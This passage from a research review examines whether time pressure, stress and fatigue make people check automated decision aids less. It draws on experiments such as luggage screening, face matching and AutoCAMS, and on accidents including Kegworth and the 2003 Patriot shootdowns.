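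Rieger and colleagues suggest several reasons why their results differ from Rice's. The earlier experiments had much stricter time limits, which may have left people little choice but to depend on the aid. The luggage task was also fairly easy and the aid only moderately reliable, so people did better without the aid and had good reason not to depend on it much.

The response times support the first reason. The reported averages imply that people with ten seconds took about 3.1 seconds to find a weapon and 6.5 seconds to clear a harmless bag. A five-second limit therefore left enough time for most successful searches, but less than the average time taken to clear a bag. People also adapted to the limit by uncovering the image about 30% faster.

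The argument that people did not need the aid fits the ten-second group better than the five-second group. People with five seconds were about as accurate as the aid (83.7% compared with 85%) but worse at distinguishing dangerous bags from harmless ones (a sensitivity score of 1.96 compared with 2.59). They could have relied on the aid more with little loss of accuracy, and perhaps some gain, but they apparently did not.

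The experiment also produced a pattern that looks like narrowed attention. Seventy percent of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. When people had five seconds, they were 4.8 percentage points more accurate if the weapon was in that quarter than if it was elsewhere, but when they had ten seconds there was no difference. This resembles Hockey's finding that noise strengthens the preference for likely locations. A simpler explanation is that people started with the likely quarter and ran out of time for the others, although this does not apply to Hockey's second noise experiment.

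Time pressure also raised the rate of missed weapons more (9.4 points) than the rate of false alarms (4.0 points). The task's rules may have contributed, because failing to answer in time counted as answering "no weapon". A deadline favours whichever answer is the default when time runs out, as with a program that goes ahead unless the operator objects.

### Advice before or after a first judgement

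In the 2021 luggage experiment, people saw the aid's advice before they saw the bag, so they could not first form their own view. Rieger and Manzey (2020) tested both orders in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure*. The advice came before the inspection in the first experiment, and between the inspection and the final decision in the second. People inspected luggage images for 4.5 or 9 seconds, either alone, with a highly reliable aid or with a less reliable one.

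When the advice came first, the shorter time limit harmed performance whether or not people had an aid. When the advice came second, the shorter limit harmed only people working without an aid, and even the less reliable aid prevented the harm. Time pressure never improved overall performance, unlike in Rice and Keller's experiment. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

One explanation is that early advice gives a hurried person a reason to stop looking, whereas advice that comes after the inspection can fill gaps in it. By then the person has also made a judgement without the advice, even if it is a weak one. However, the order of the advice differed between the two experiments but not within either, so other differences between them may have contributed. Good overall performance also doesn't mean that people caught the aid's mistakes, since someone who replaces a poor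 first judgement with reliable advice will usually do well.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, used the same order and recorded people's answers before and after the advice. Their 129 participants saw pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether they showed the same person. After the photographs disappeared, participants gave an answer, saw the output of a simulated face recognition system and answered again. Neither answer had a time limit. The experimenters had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

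| Time to look at the faces | Right before the advice | Right after the advice | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

The first column of percentages can be calculated from the other averages that Hua and colleagues report. People changed their answers significantly more often after two seconds than after ten, which is what the paper's title means by increased reliance. But Hua and colleagues point out that people make more mistakes after a short look, so they disagree with an accurate system more often and have more answers to change.

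A rough calculation suggests that this explains most of the effect. Because the system was nearly always right, about as many first answers disagreed with it as were wrong. Dividing the share of answers changed by the share of first answers that were wrong gives 48% at two seconds, 49% at five and 46% at ten. People gave way to the system in about half of their disagreements however long they had looked, so time pressure made their own evidence worse without making them much more deferential.

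The effect on wrong advice is less clear. When the system was wrong about a pair of faces, people's accuracy after seeing its advice fell by 44% of its initial level at a viewing time of two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten. These declines did not differ significantly, but the system made only two mistakes at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real increase in how often people accepted errors. An earlier version with an easier set of faces showed the predicted pattern, but the result was not significant.

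Whether people switched to the system's answer depended more on their confidence in their own first answer than on whether the system was right. When they had called their first answer a guess, they switched on 33% of pairs where the system was wrong and 30% of pairs where it was right. When they had said they were sure, they switched 6.7% of the time in both cases. They could not look at the photographs again after seeing the system's answer, so these figures show how they weighed it against what they remembered, not whether they would have checked it.

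In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 military cadets and officers decided whether to launch simulated drone attacks, with 4 or 15 seconds for each decision. In half of the conditions, an AI system gave advice after they had reviewed the scenario. Only the type of scenario had a reported significant effect on how often they attacked. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average sense of responsibility fell from 75.2 to 69.1 with the AI system and from 73.3 to 70.8 under the shorter limit. Attack rates alone do not show whether participants followed wrong advice, so the experiment cannot establish whether feeling less responsible made them check less. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured reliance more directly in computational pathology, where the average weight people put on AI advice rose from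 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure.

### Asking the computer for a plan

Some aids give advice only when asked, so using them more can be a deliberate choice. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, describes a study of one such aid at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Participants, mostly students, matched missiles to missions by hand or asked a program to suggest a full set of matches. The program's suggestions always obeyed the fixed constraints, such as the type of warhead a mission needed, but were usually not the best available. The analysis covered 16 people, who each did one scenario at a comfortable pace and one under time pressure.

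Both scenarios lasted five minutes. In the pressured one, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the missions' priorities, leaving 90 seconds to revise the plan. The odds of calling the program more often were twice as high in this scenario (95% interval 1.16 to 3.42). Overall performance did not differ significantly.

Time pressure is one possible reason for the extra calls, but the new orders also gave people a second problem to solve, and they might have asked for a second plan even with another five minutes. Boussemart and colleagues found no difference in calls during the first three and a half minutes, which suggests that the two scenarios were equally difficult at first. This result does not separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of having to start again, as a scenario with the same new orders and plenty of time would have done.

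People who call the program more often may still check its plans. The researchers counted common sequences of actions, including one in which people chose a criterion, asked for a plan and then evaluated the matches. None of the sequences became significantly more or less common under pressure, although 16 people are too few to rule out a change. The best result under pressure came from someone who had the program draw up a plan and then improved one pair of missiles by hand.

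Several other participants said afterwards that they should have used the program after the new orders but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Pressure may have reduced their use of automation. This fits the argument that narrowing strengthens attention to whatever a person already treats as central, which for someone planning by hand is the manual plan. But they gave these accounts in hindsight and had little training with the program, so they may not have thought of it in time.

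### Explanations take time to read

If a deadline leaves too little time to verify advice, a designer might try to speed up verification by showing the reasons for the advice, which researchers call transparency. Tatasciore and Loft tested this in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to choose the best uncrewed vehicle for a mission by accepting or rejecting an aid's advice.

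With 12 seconds, people used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload than with the longer limit. A more transparent display made them more accurate and increased their trust in the aid, but it did not reduce the harm from the shorter limit. People had to read the display's explanation and compare it with the mission, and Tatasciore and Loft conclude that time pressure can affect how people process even highly transparent information.

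*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes what such a display can contain, using an experiment on a similar task that did not vary time limits. People compared two vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them, which were weighted differently for each mission. Rain and other conditions on the map could change these figures. The less transparent display showed how the aid rated the importance of each capability. The more transparent one also showed which conditions the aid took into account and their predicted effects on each plan.

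A display like this could help someone find a mistake if they look at the map to see whether the aid has missed the rain, but reading the explanation alone is not a cross-check. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that the benefit Tatasciore and Loft found came more from accepting right advice than from rejecting wrong advice. Salatino and colleagues add that people in that experiment caught fewer of the aid's errors when they had less time.

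An explanation can replace checking. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, people could verify advice with a calculator but lost money each time they did. With a more transparent aid, they verified less, and their decisions were no more accurate. They verified more and rejected more wrong advice when the stakes were higher. The experiment varied the stakes, not the time limit, but a deadline also gives people a reason not to verify, so hurried people might likewise rely on an explanation instead.

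### When it is better to rely more

Relying more on an automated aid under a deadline is often sensible. If all mistakes are equally bad, someone who cannot tell good advice from bad does best to follow whichever is right more often, the aid or their own judgement. A deadline makes the person's judgement worse but usually doesn't change the aid's accuracy, so the aid can become the better choice. People sometimes make a similar adjustment without automation. In one comparison in *Time-pressure effects on performance in a base-rate task* (2004), time pressure led people to predict the more likely outcome more often, which improved their performance.

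By this standard, Hua's participants relied on the system too little at every viewing time. If they had always accepted its verdict, they would have been right 92.3% of the time, but the answers they gave were right less than 80% of the time. First answers that people called definite were right only 73.9% of the time, so even feeling sure was not a good reason to overrule the system. If their mistakes were unrelated to the system's, a person who was sure and disagreed with it had about a 19% chance of being right.

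A person who always accepts the system's decision catches none of its mistakes. A border agency that employs people to catch those mistakes would need to give its staff better evidence, such as more photographs, and time to use it. Telling staff to overrule the system whenever they feel sure would make the results worse.

The luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues is less one-sided because the aid and people make different mistakes. The table compares them at the two time limits. The figures for people are calculated from the reported averages and combine bags they judged with and without the aid.

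| Who decides | Weapons missed, per 100 weapons | False alarms, per 100 harmless bags |
|---|---|---|
| People with 10 seconds | 5.7 | 13.5 |
| People with 5 seconds | 15.1 | 17.5 |
| The aid alone | 3.3 | 26.7 |

Half of the bags in the experiment held a weapon. With ten seconds per bag, people who switched to always following the aid would cause 5.5 extra false alarms for each additional weapon they found. With five seconds, they would cause only about 0.8. Following the aid is therefore a much better tradeoff under the shorter deadline, even though the aid is no more accurate.

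Weapons are far rarer at an airport. If one bag in 1,000 held a weapon and the error rates stayed the same, following the automated advice on every bag under the five-second limit would cause nearly 800 extra false alarms for each additional weapon found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long it takes to open a bag and how much harm a missed weapon would do.

A hurried screener can also check only some of the aid's verdicts. In the experiment, the aid raised 37 alarms in each block of 60 bags, eight of which (22%) were false. It cleared the other 23 bags, one of which (4%) held a weapon. If alarms and clearances take equally long to check and a check is equally likely to catch either kind of mistake, the screener should start with the alarms, unless missing a weapon is more than about five times as bad as stopping a harmless bag, in which case the screener should start with the cleared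 bags.

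## Do people check less when they are stressed but not rushed?

If people with plenty of time still check an automated aid less when they are stressed, something other than time pressure must be responsible. Few experiments have stressed users of such an aid without also rushing them. Most of those recorded how often people followed the aid's advice, but not whether they looked at other evidence first.

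### A stressful interview and two AI partners

McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, tested 80 people at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. Seventy-five were on active duty, and 63 were men. Thirty-nine went through the Trier test, and the others went through a harmless version. Everyone then did 100 rounds of a task in which they guessed whether 1, 2 or 3 would come next in a sequence. Two AI partners took turns, ten rounds at a time. After each guess, the current partner gave its answer and the participant made a final choice. One partner was right 90% of the time and the other 60%, but the experimenters had told participants that both were right about 90% of the time.

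The Trier test induced stress, raising both cortisol and anxiety ratings. McGuire and Bernkopf predicted that stress would increase reliance, measured as the share of disagreements in which the participant switched to the partner's answer. Stress had no significant effect on reliance in the sample as a whole. Stressed and unstressed participants both relied more on the better partner. However, with groups of this size, the study had a good chance of detecting only fairly large differences, of about 0.6 standard deviations or more.

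The experiment also varied motivation. Everyone earned 40 cents for each correct answer, but only half of the participants knew this while they were working. Among the men who did not know, those who had been through the Trier test relied on the 90% partner about 0.8 standard deviations less than those who had not. Stress made no difference among the men who knew about the money.

This subgroup result is weak evidence. There were too few women to compare with the men, and McGuire and Bernkopf looked at the men separately when the men's results differed from the whole sample's, which makes chance findings more likely to be reported. They could have found an effect of stress in any of four comparisons, with either partner and with or without the known incentive. Even if stress had no effect, at least one of the four would come out significant about 19% of the time. The result also goes against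 the hypothesis, because these men followed the aid less under stress.

Following it less was probably a mistake. Participants disagreed with their partners in 56% of rounds. If their errors were unrelated to the partners' errors, participants were right about half the time on their own. A partner with 90% reliability would have been right in about 86% of disagreements. Even the 60% partner would have been right in 50% of disagreements and the participant in only 33%, with both wrong in the rest. Switching was therefore more likely to be right than not switching with either partner, so a lower switching rate in this task is not a sign of more careful checking.

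The task also gave people nothing to check the advice against except their own sense of the pattern, which they had already used to make their first guess. The experiment therefore provides evidence about *d* in the earlier formula for accepting wrong recommendations (the chance of going along with wrong advice despite having contrary evidence), but almost none about *c* (the chance of looking for that evidence). The interview panel had also left by the time the task began.

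Across the whole sample, stressed participants did report significantly more trust in both partners, although McGuire and Bernkopf had expected no change. Despite this greater trust, they did not switch more often.

### Imagining an emergency

Another experiment found the opposite effect on trust. Yang, Zhu and Rau (2026), in *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction*, divided 36 people into three groups of 12. Each group read about COVID-19 pandemic events of low, medium or high severity and spent three minutes imagining being there. They then made choices about life in quarantine, such as how to arrange a day or which supplies to buy. After each choice, an AI advisor recommended an option, and they could switch to it or keep their own.

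On a seven-point scale, trust in the advisor averaged 3.7 in the high-stress group and 4.7 in the low-stress group. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted advice that went against their first choice. The largest gap was in the task of buying supplies for a group, where high-stress participants accepted 55% of such advice and low-stress participants accepted 30%. The spread of the scores implies a p-value of about 0.09 for that comparison, before correcting for the two other tasks in which a gap could have appeared.

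Six people in the high-stress group said in interviews that they relied on the advisor when choosing for others because they thought it would know better than they did what most people need. If the gap is real, responsibility for other people may matter more than fear. A nurse who would ignore a program's advice about their own diet might follow its advice about a patient's.

Yang and colleagues describe their way of inducing stress as inadequate because it relied on imagination. Negative feelings and skin conductance did rise in the high-stress group, but the medium and low groups were hard to tell apart. The choices also had no right answers, so accepting every recommendation was not an error, and the experiment can't show whether stress makes people miss an advisor's mistakes.

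They also recorded activity in the prefrontal cortex at 19 points on the forehead. While people chose alone, activity rose significantly at nine points in the high-stress group and three in the low-stress group. With the advisor, it rose significantly at four points in the high-stress group and seven in the low-stress group. Yang and colleagues connect the drop in the high-stress group to its lower trust. The drop could equally mean that stressed people left more of the thinking to the advisor, which would fit the hypothesis better. But with 12 people in each group, the number of points that reach significance can change a good deal by chance.

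### Paying for mistakes

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) used a task with right answers and separated the threat of a loss from a time limit. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, which people do barely better than chance. Participants answered, saw an AI system's prediction and answered again. The researchers chose the reviews so that the prediction was wrong half the time.

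Each person worked under three conditions. In the first, the baseline, a correct answer earned 50 cents. In the second, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents. In the third, people earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. They spent about 30 seconds on each review in the first two conditions and 20 seconds in the third, so the threat of losing money did not make them hurry.

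The researchers measured how often people who had started with the right answer kept it when the AI system was wrong. People had no deadline, but when wrong answers cost them money, this rate fell by 6% among those who saw only the prediction and by 8% among those who also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT. It did not fall among people who saw the review with the influential words highlighted.

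Among people who saw ChatGPT's explanations, however, the threat also reduced switches from a wrong answer to correct advice by 5%. If they had only become more deferential, they should have accepted more of the correct advice too. They may instead have become worse at telling good advice from bad. Each person saw only four wrong predictions under each set of rules, so these percentages are based on very few decisions per person.

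The prospect of losing 80 cents may not cause acute stress, especially since the study guaranteed participants a wage of $20 an hour, which limited what they could lose. A penalty also gives people a reason to be careful. Because the whole review was on the screen, the experiment recorded participants' decisions but not whether they had checked.

### Noise in the control room

Researchers can use noise to put people under strain for hours without setting a deadline. Two experiments did this with AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system. In one, 60 people trained for four hours and then worked for another four, partly in noise and partly in quiet. They controlled how much of the work the automation did. Some could change its level whenever they liked, others received prompts, and the rest had to choose at set points. Noise harmed performance less than it might have, partly because people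 chose higher levels of automation when it was noisy.

People in this experiment clearly relied more on automation under a stressor, but that does not mean they checked less. An operator might hand control of the oxygen valve to the automation and then watch the oxygen level more closely than before. Delegating work to cope with noise may also be good management, and it helped in this experiment.

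The second experiment compared 36 people who either set the level of automation themselves or had the computer set it for them. Those who set it themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident. This result does not show whether people in noise opened fewer readings before accepting a diagnosis. The best evidence on that is still Hockey's three-display experiment from 1973, in which people in noise took fewer second looks before reporting a fault, although they had no automated advice to verify.

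### A night without sleep

One study did fully record how AutoCAMS operators checked under strain, but the strain came from sleep loss. The Berlin researchers who had developed the simulation published the experiment in 2011. Each of the 32 engineering students who took part worked a day session and a night session a week apart. The day session ran from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m., and the night session ran from 4 to 8 a.m., when the students had been awake for more than 20 hours.

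The students had trained for four hours and passed a test. The experimenters had warned them that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. In each session, the students dealt with faults alone for 40 minutes, with the aid for two hours and then alone again. The aid gave 18 diagnoses in the first session, all correct. In the second, it gave another 18 correct ones and then a wrong one. Half of the students received the wrong diagnosis during the day and half at night.

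| | By day | After more than 20 hours awake |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Time from alarm to first repair order | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The students opened more of the necessary readings at night and took longer before acting. The researchers had thought that sleepy people might check less to save effort. In earlier experiments, operators who lost a night's sleep had gathered information in less demanding ways. If time of day made no difference, a split in errors at least as uneven as seven to one would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

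The click log also shows that the errors made by day came largely from not looking. The nine students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed, while the seven who accepted it had opened an average of 61.5%. In the first AutoCAMS experiment, most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened everything. The seven students here had checked less than the others throughout the session, and their checks had become less complete as it went on. The other AutoCAMS experiments did not show people gradually becoming careless in this way, but seven people are too few to say how common it is.

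Errors are harder to compare than checks, because each student's checking was recorded both by day and at night, but each student met the wrong diagnosis only once, always in the second session. Students who met it at night had worked their first session by day, and vice versa. The two groups therefore differed in how they first got to know the aid as well as in how tired they were when it failed.

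### Getting up at five in the morning

In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues tested whether the extra checking would appear when people had not lost a night of sleep. Forty-nine people worked on AutoCAMS at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. The 5 a.m. group looked at the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often, and the difference was clearest just before the aid's first wrong diagnosis.

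The early group took more diagnostic steps for the wrong diagnosis than for an earlier, correct one, while the afternoon group took the same number for both. The direct test of this difference between the groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.08). Only 17% of the repairs people ordered after the wrong diagnosis were correct, and the early group did no better than the afternoon group despite its extra steps.

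Training may be the reason. Clegg and colleagues gave participants 30 to 40 minutes of instruction and five minutes of practice, whereas the Berlin students had a four-hour session and a test. Novices often don't know what the readings should show, and in that case opening the right ones doesn't help them. Getting tired or stressed people to look at the evidence is therefore only worthwhile if they can interpret it.

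The early group did, however, miss more red warning lights on a different task that combined several jobs. People detected 64% of the lights at 5 a.m. and 85% at 5 p.m. This difference appeared only when another part of the task was difficult. People generally rate watching for the light as boring and unimportant, so they may have neglected it to keep up their performance on the rest of the task.

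### Tired sonar operators

In a more recent study, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 36 military personnel trained to look for threats in sonar images of the sea floor. The operators stayed awake for about 24 hours and did four sessions, one without an aid and three with one. The aid drew a dashed circle around possible targets, and the operator accepted or rejected each circle. The aid sometimes circled harmless objects or missed real targets.

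| Session with the aid | Wrong cues accepted | Correct cues rejected | Trust in the aid, out of 7 | Average time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 26.8% | 21.7% | 3.4 | 103 minutes |
| After midnight | 21.2% | 17.4% | 3.2 | 84 minutes |
| The next morning | 23.1% | 19.4% | 2.9 | 73 minutes |

Smith and colleagues conclude that tiredness did not change how people used the aid. The evidence is good for correct cues, where the data were almost ten times as likely if tiredness had no effect as if it had one. For wrong cues, the data were about equally likely either way, so it is still unclear whether tiredness had an effect, though there was no sign that tired operators accepted many more wrong cues.

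The operators finished almost 30% sooner in the last session than when they were rested. They may have inspected each object less, but they were also getting better at the task, and in an earlier study by the same group operators sped up in the same way without an aid. The tired sessions always came last, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of fatigue from those of practice. It also did not measure how closely operators looked at a cued object before accepting it.

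As the night went on, operators became more confident in their false alarms, with their average rating rising from 2.1 to 2.5 out of 5, but no more confident in their correct detections. The navy uses such ratings to decide what to send to investigate a contact, so this added confidence could cause trouble later. It also gives tired operators less reason to recheck their mistakes.

In this study, trust fell while acceptance stayed much the same. Trust also fell in the quarantine experiment and rose after the Trier test, but acceptance did not clearly follow in either case. So asking stressed people how much they trust an aid is a poor way to find out whether they are checking it.

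### Hockey's model of compensatory control

The Berlin researchers explained their result with Hockey's 1997 model. In this model, people under strain keep comparing how well a task is going with how well they want it to go. When they fall short, they can try harder, which is tiring and unpleasant, or they can lower their standards or switch to an easier way of working. Usually they protect the goal that matters most and let less important ones slip.

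Suppose a nurse near the end of a night shift has to verify a dose recommended by software and also keep a chart up to date. When the nurse is fresh, the check takes 6 units of effort and the chart takes 3, and the nurse can comfortably sustain 10. Tiredness increases the effort each job takes by half, bringing the total to 13.5. The nurse can push on with both for a while or neglect one. If the nurse sees verifying the dose as the main job, the check continues, taking 9 units, and the chart falls behind. If the main job is giving the drug on time, the nurse treats the check as an extra task and skips it.

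The students in the sleep-loss experiment behaved like the first nurse. At night they reported more effort and a higher workload, and they became slower at a secondary task, clicking an icon to confirm a radio link, but they kept diagnosing faults correctly. Their instructions had made checking part of the main task, so they kept checking when they prioritized that task.

Compensation explains the sleepy students' extra checking better than Easterbrook's hypothesis does. The hypothesis suggests that low arousal widened the range of cues they used, so they opened more readings without any special effort. But a general widening of attention does not fit their slower responses on the secondary task or the higher ratings of effort.

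Hockey's model is hard to test because it can accommodate almost any result. Under the model, strained people who check as much as before are trying harder, and those who check less have lowered their standards. The Berlin researchers derived both predictions before running the experiment. To test the model, an experimenter has to establish in advance which goal people put first and then measure effort separately from performance.

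### Fatigue is not a weaker form of fear

The sleep-loss experiment does not show that frightened people check more. Sleepiness builds up over hours, and people usually know they are sleepy, so the students had time to notice that they might make mistakes and to adopt a more careful routine. A pilot who hears a fire warning has no time to adjust, and may not realise that their judgement has changed.

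The motives also differ. The Berlin researchers suggest that opening readings may have helped the students stay awake, because they had little else to do. The students gained nothing by finishing a check early, since the session would last four hours anyway. A frightened person is already alert and may want the decision to be over, as Keinan's students perhaps did.

The fatigue experiments rule out the general claim that any strain on operators makes them check less. They are another reason not to pool data on fatigue and fear, since opposite effects on checking could cancel out.

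### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have threatened people, given them enough time, and recorded what evidence they opened before accepting advice that might be wrong. Keinan's comes close, but it had no automated aid. McGuire and Bernkopf used aids and a strong stressor, but gave people no evidence to open. The sleep-loss experiment had an aid and recorded what people opened, but it didn't threaten them.

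AutoCAMS could provide most of what an experiment on this question needs, because it already logs which readings people open. Participants could work under threat of shock during some faults and without that threat during others.

In the current simulation, a clock starts when the alarm comes on, and the oxygen level can drift out of range while the operator is still diagnosing the fault. This puts mild time pressure on operators, and a frightened person may feel it more. To remove it, the experimenter would have to take away the clock and hold the oxygen steady until the operator ordered a repair. Each period of threat should also last a fixed time, so that nobody could escape it by accepting a diagnosis quickly.

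Some participants would have to work without the aid, as in the deadline experiments, to show whether threat reduces checking more among people who see the aid's diagnosis than among those who don't.

The experimenter would also have to confirm that people felt threatened, and the results from Nicole and colleagues are a reason not to rely on heart rate alone. Stopping the simulation to ask participants what the readings had shown, as in the second AutoCAMS experiment, would help explain any errors.

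The number of participants needed depends on whether the experiment mainly measures checking or errors. Checking can be measured on every fault, so about 50 people would be enough to detect a moderate within-person difference of 0.4 standard deviations. A wrong diagnosis surprises people only once, so each participant provides a single usable answer about errors. If a quarter of calm people followed the wrong diagnosis and threat raised that to 40%, an experiment would need about 300 people for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The AutoCAMS experiments on calm and sleepy students had between 32 and 88 participants.

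## Do accidents show this mechanism at work?

Real emergencies are more dangerous than anything an experimenter could ethically arrange, and investigators can sometimes reconstruct them second by second. A clear example of the stress mechanism would need a wrong automated output, independent evidence the crew could have checked, and a record that they did not use it. It would also need some sign of acute stress other than the mistake itself. Otherwise investigators would be reasoning in a circle, inferring stress from the mistake and then using it to explain the mistake.

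### A burnt-out light over the Everglades

On 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 was approaching Miami when the green light that confirms the nose wheel is down failed to come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, switched on the autopilot and tried to fix the light, whose two bulbs had burned out. Six minutes later the aircraft flew into the Everglades, and 101 people died.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973), the captain may have pushed the control wheel while turning to speak to the flight engineer, which would have stopped the autopilot from holding altitude. The aircraft began to descend when the engines lost power a few minutes later. A warning tone sounded for half a second when the aircraft was 250 feet below the chosen altitude. The altimeters also showed the descent,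 but nobody mentioned it until seven seconds before the crash, 87 seconds after the tone.

So the automation had signaled the problem correctly, if briefly. The NTSB found that the crew did not hear the tone. The recorders establish only that nobody commented on it or corrected the descent, and a pilot could have heard the tone without taking in what it meant. The investigators also thought that one pilot had probably reduced power on purpose because the aircraft was flying too fast. If so, that pilot was reading the airspeed indicator while missing the altimeter.

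The investigators also considered whether the captain's vision itself had narrowed, because he had a brain tumour that could have affected his peripheral sight. They rejected this as a cause after family, friends and fellow pilots said he had shown no sign of peripheral vision problems.

There was no reported sign of acute stress. Survivors described the flight as routine until the impact, and 28 seconds beforehand the crew asked to turn back towards the airport, in wording that suggests they were calm. The NTSB blamed preoccupation with the light, and warned more generally that crews neglect their instruments when they rely too much on automatic equipment. The accident fits attentional tunneling, which can have any cause, much better than narrowing under stress.

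An air traffic controller also came close to catching the error. The controller's radar showed the aircraft at 900 feet, but such readings were sometimes wrong for up to three sweeps. The controller asked how things were "comin' along", without mentioning altitude, and the crew, who had not looked at their altimeters, replied that they wanted to turn round. This reassured the controller, although the reply, while independent of the radar, contained no information about altitude.

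### The wrong engine at Kegworth

On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing through 28,300 feet when a fan blade broke in its left engine. The pilots felt heavy shuddering and smelled burning. They throttled back the right engine, which was working normally, and then shut it down. The left engine failed shortly before the aircraft was due to land, and it crashed near Kegworth, England. Of the 126 people on board, 47 died.

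Trimble (1990), in *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire*, found that no automatic warning went off when the blade broke. The crew had no automated recommendation to accept or reject, so the case can only show how people check their own diagnosis. The crew had good evidence to check theirs against. The left engine's speed fluctuated and its vibration gauge stayed at maximum for about three minutes, while the right engine's readings were steady.

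Both pilots said they had looked at the engine instruments. The captain said he got no clear indication from the instruments. The first officer said, "It's the le... it's the right one," and later could not remember what had led to that conclusion. Trimble suggests that the first officer may have looked during a six-second lull in the fluctuations. If the pilots' accounts are right, the first error resembles that of the AutoCAMS students who opened the necessary readings but did not take them in.

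The captain ordered the engine throttled back 19 seconds after the shuddering began, but the crew did not cut off its fuel until more than a minute and a half later. The voice recording contains no evidence that they checked the instruments again in that time. It would not have captured a silent glance, but neither pilot noticed the vibration gauge.

The crew thought they had confirmed that the right engine was the damaged one, because the shuddering stopped within two seconds after they throttled it back. Trimble thinks the left engine recovered mainly because they had just disconnected the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power automatically. If so, the shuddering would presumably have stopped whichever engine they throttled back, so the fact that it stopped didn't show which one was damaged. Few people would have realised this at the time.

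The captain did look for evidence outside the cockpit by asking the senior cabin attendant whether there had been smoke in the cabin. There had, but the smoke could not show which engine had failed, because both supplied air to the cabin. Three other attendants and many passengers had seen fire coming from the left engine. Nobody told the pilots, and the captain's question about smoke would not have prompted anyone to mention the fire.

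Stress is mostly inferred from the situation. Trimble reasons that such a severe and unfamiliar problem must have raised the pilots' arousal, and that this could make people decide too quickly and then fail to question the decision. But nobody measured their arousal, and Trimble found no evidence that stress had affected them abnormally.

The pilots had other reasons to miss the gauge. Its pointer was small, older vibration gauges had a reputation for being unreliable, and the pilots had not practised using this one to find a fault. Workload also interfered. About seven minutes after the shuddering began, the captain started to review what had happened, but a radio message interrupted him and he never resumed. By then the gauge's reading had fallen to near normal. It returned to maximum when the crew increased power during the approach, nearly four minutes before the engine failed, and again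 neither pilot remarked on it.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks and shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. These cases fit the hypothesis more closely because the automation was wrong and people acted on its output.

On 22 March a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The operators had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

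The crew could also consult the aircraft's transponder, which military aircraft carry to identify themselves as friendly by answering a coded radio query. The Tornado did not answer, probably because its transponder had lost power. However, the Patriot software already treated a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the missing reply added little to what the crew had seen on the display. It was also weak evidence of an enemy. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted version of this identification system had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises.

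The operators had few other checks. They had not received the codes for a second, unencrypted query. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting might have killed them if the missile had been real.

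The danger and time pressure are therefore well documented, but their effect on the operators' attention is not. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports US Central Command's conclusion that the operators believed they were defending themselves and had followed the rules. This is evidence that they perceived a threat, but it does not show that they overlooked anything. A calm crew with the same display and training might well have fired too.

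In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) attributes the shootings to training and design. A general had asked the US Army Research Laboratory, where Hawley worked, to find out how the army had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable. Tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, but operator training did not cover this. Crews practised fixed drills and learned to react quickly and trust the system, and the army often gave important positions to inexperienced people.

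Hawley calls the result automation bias. The Tornado case barely meets the definition by Jovchevski and colleagues, which requires enough time to verify and contrary evidence that the person could have obtained.

The second shooting, on 2 April, killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Two Patriot batteries had told a command centre that they had detected an Iraqi missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The command centre must have seen two reports as better evidence than one. But if both batteries classified targets by the same rules, both could misidentify the same aircraft for the same reason.

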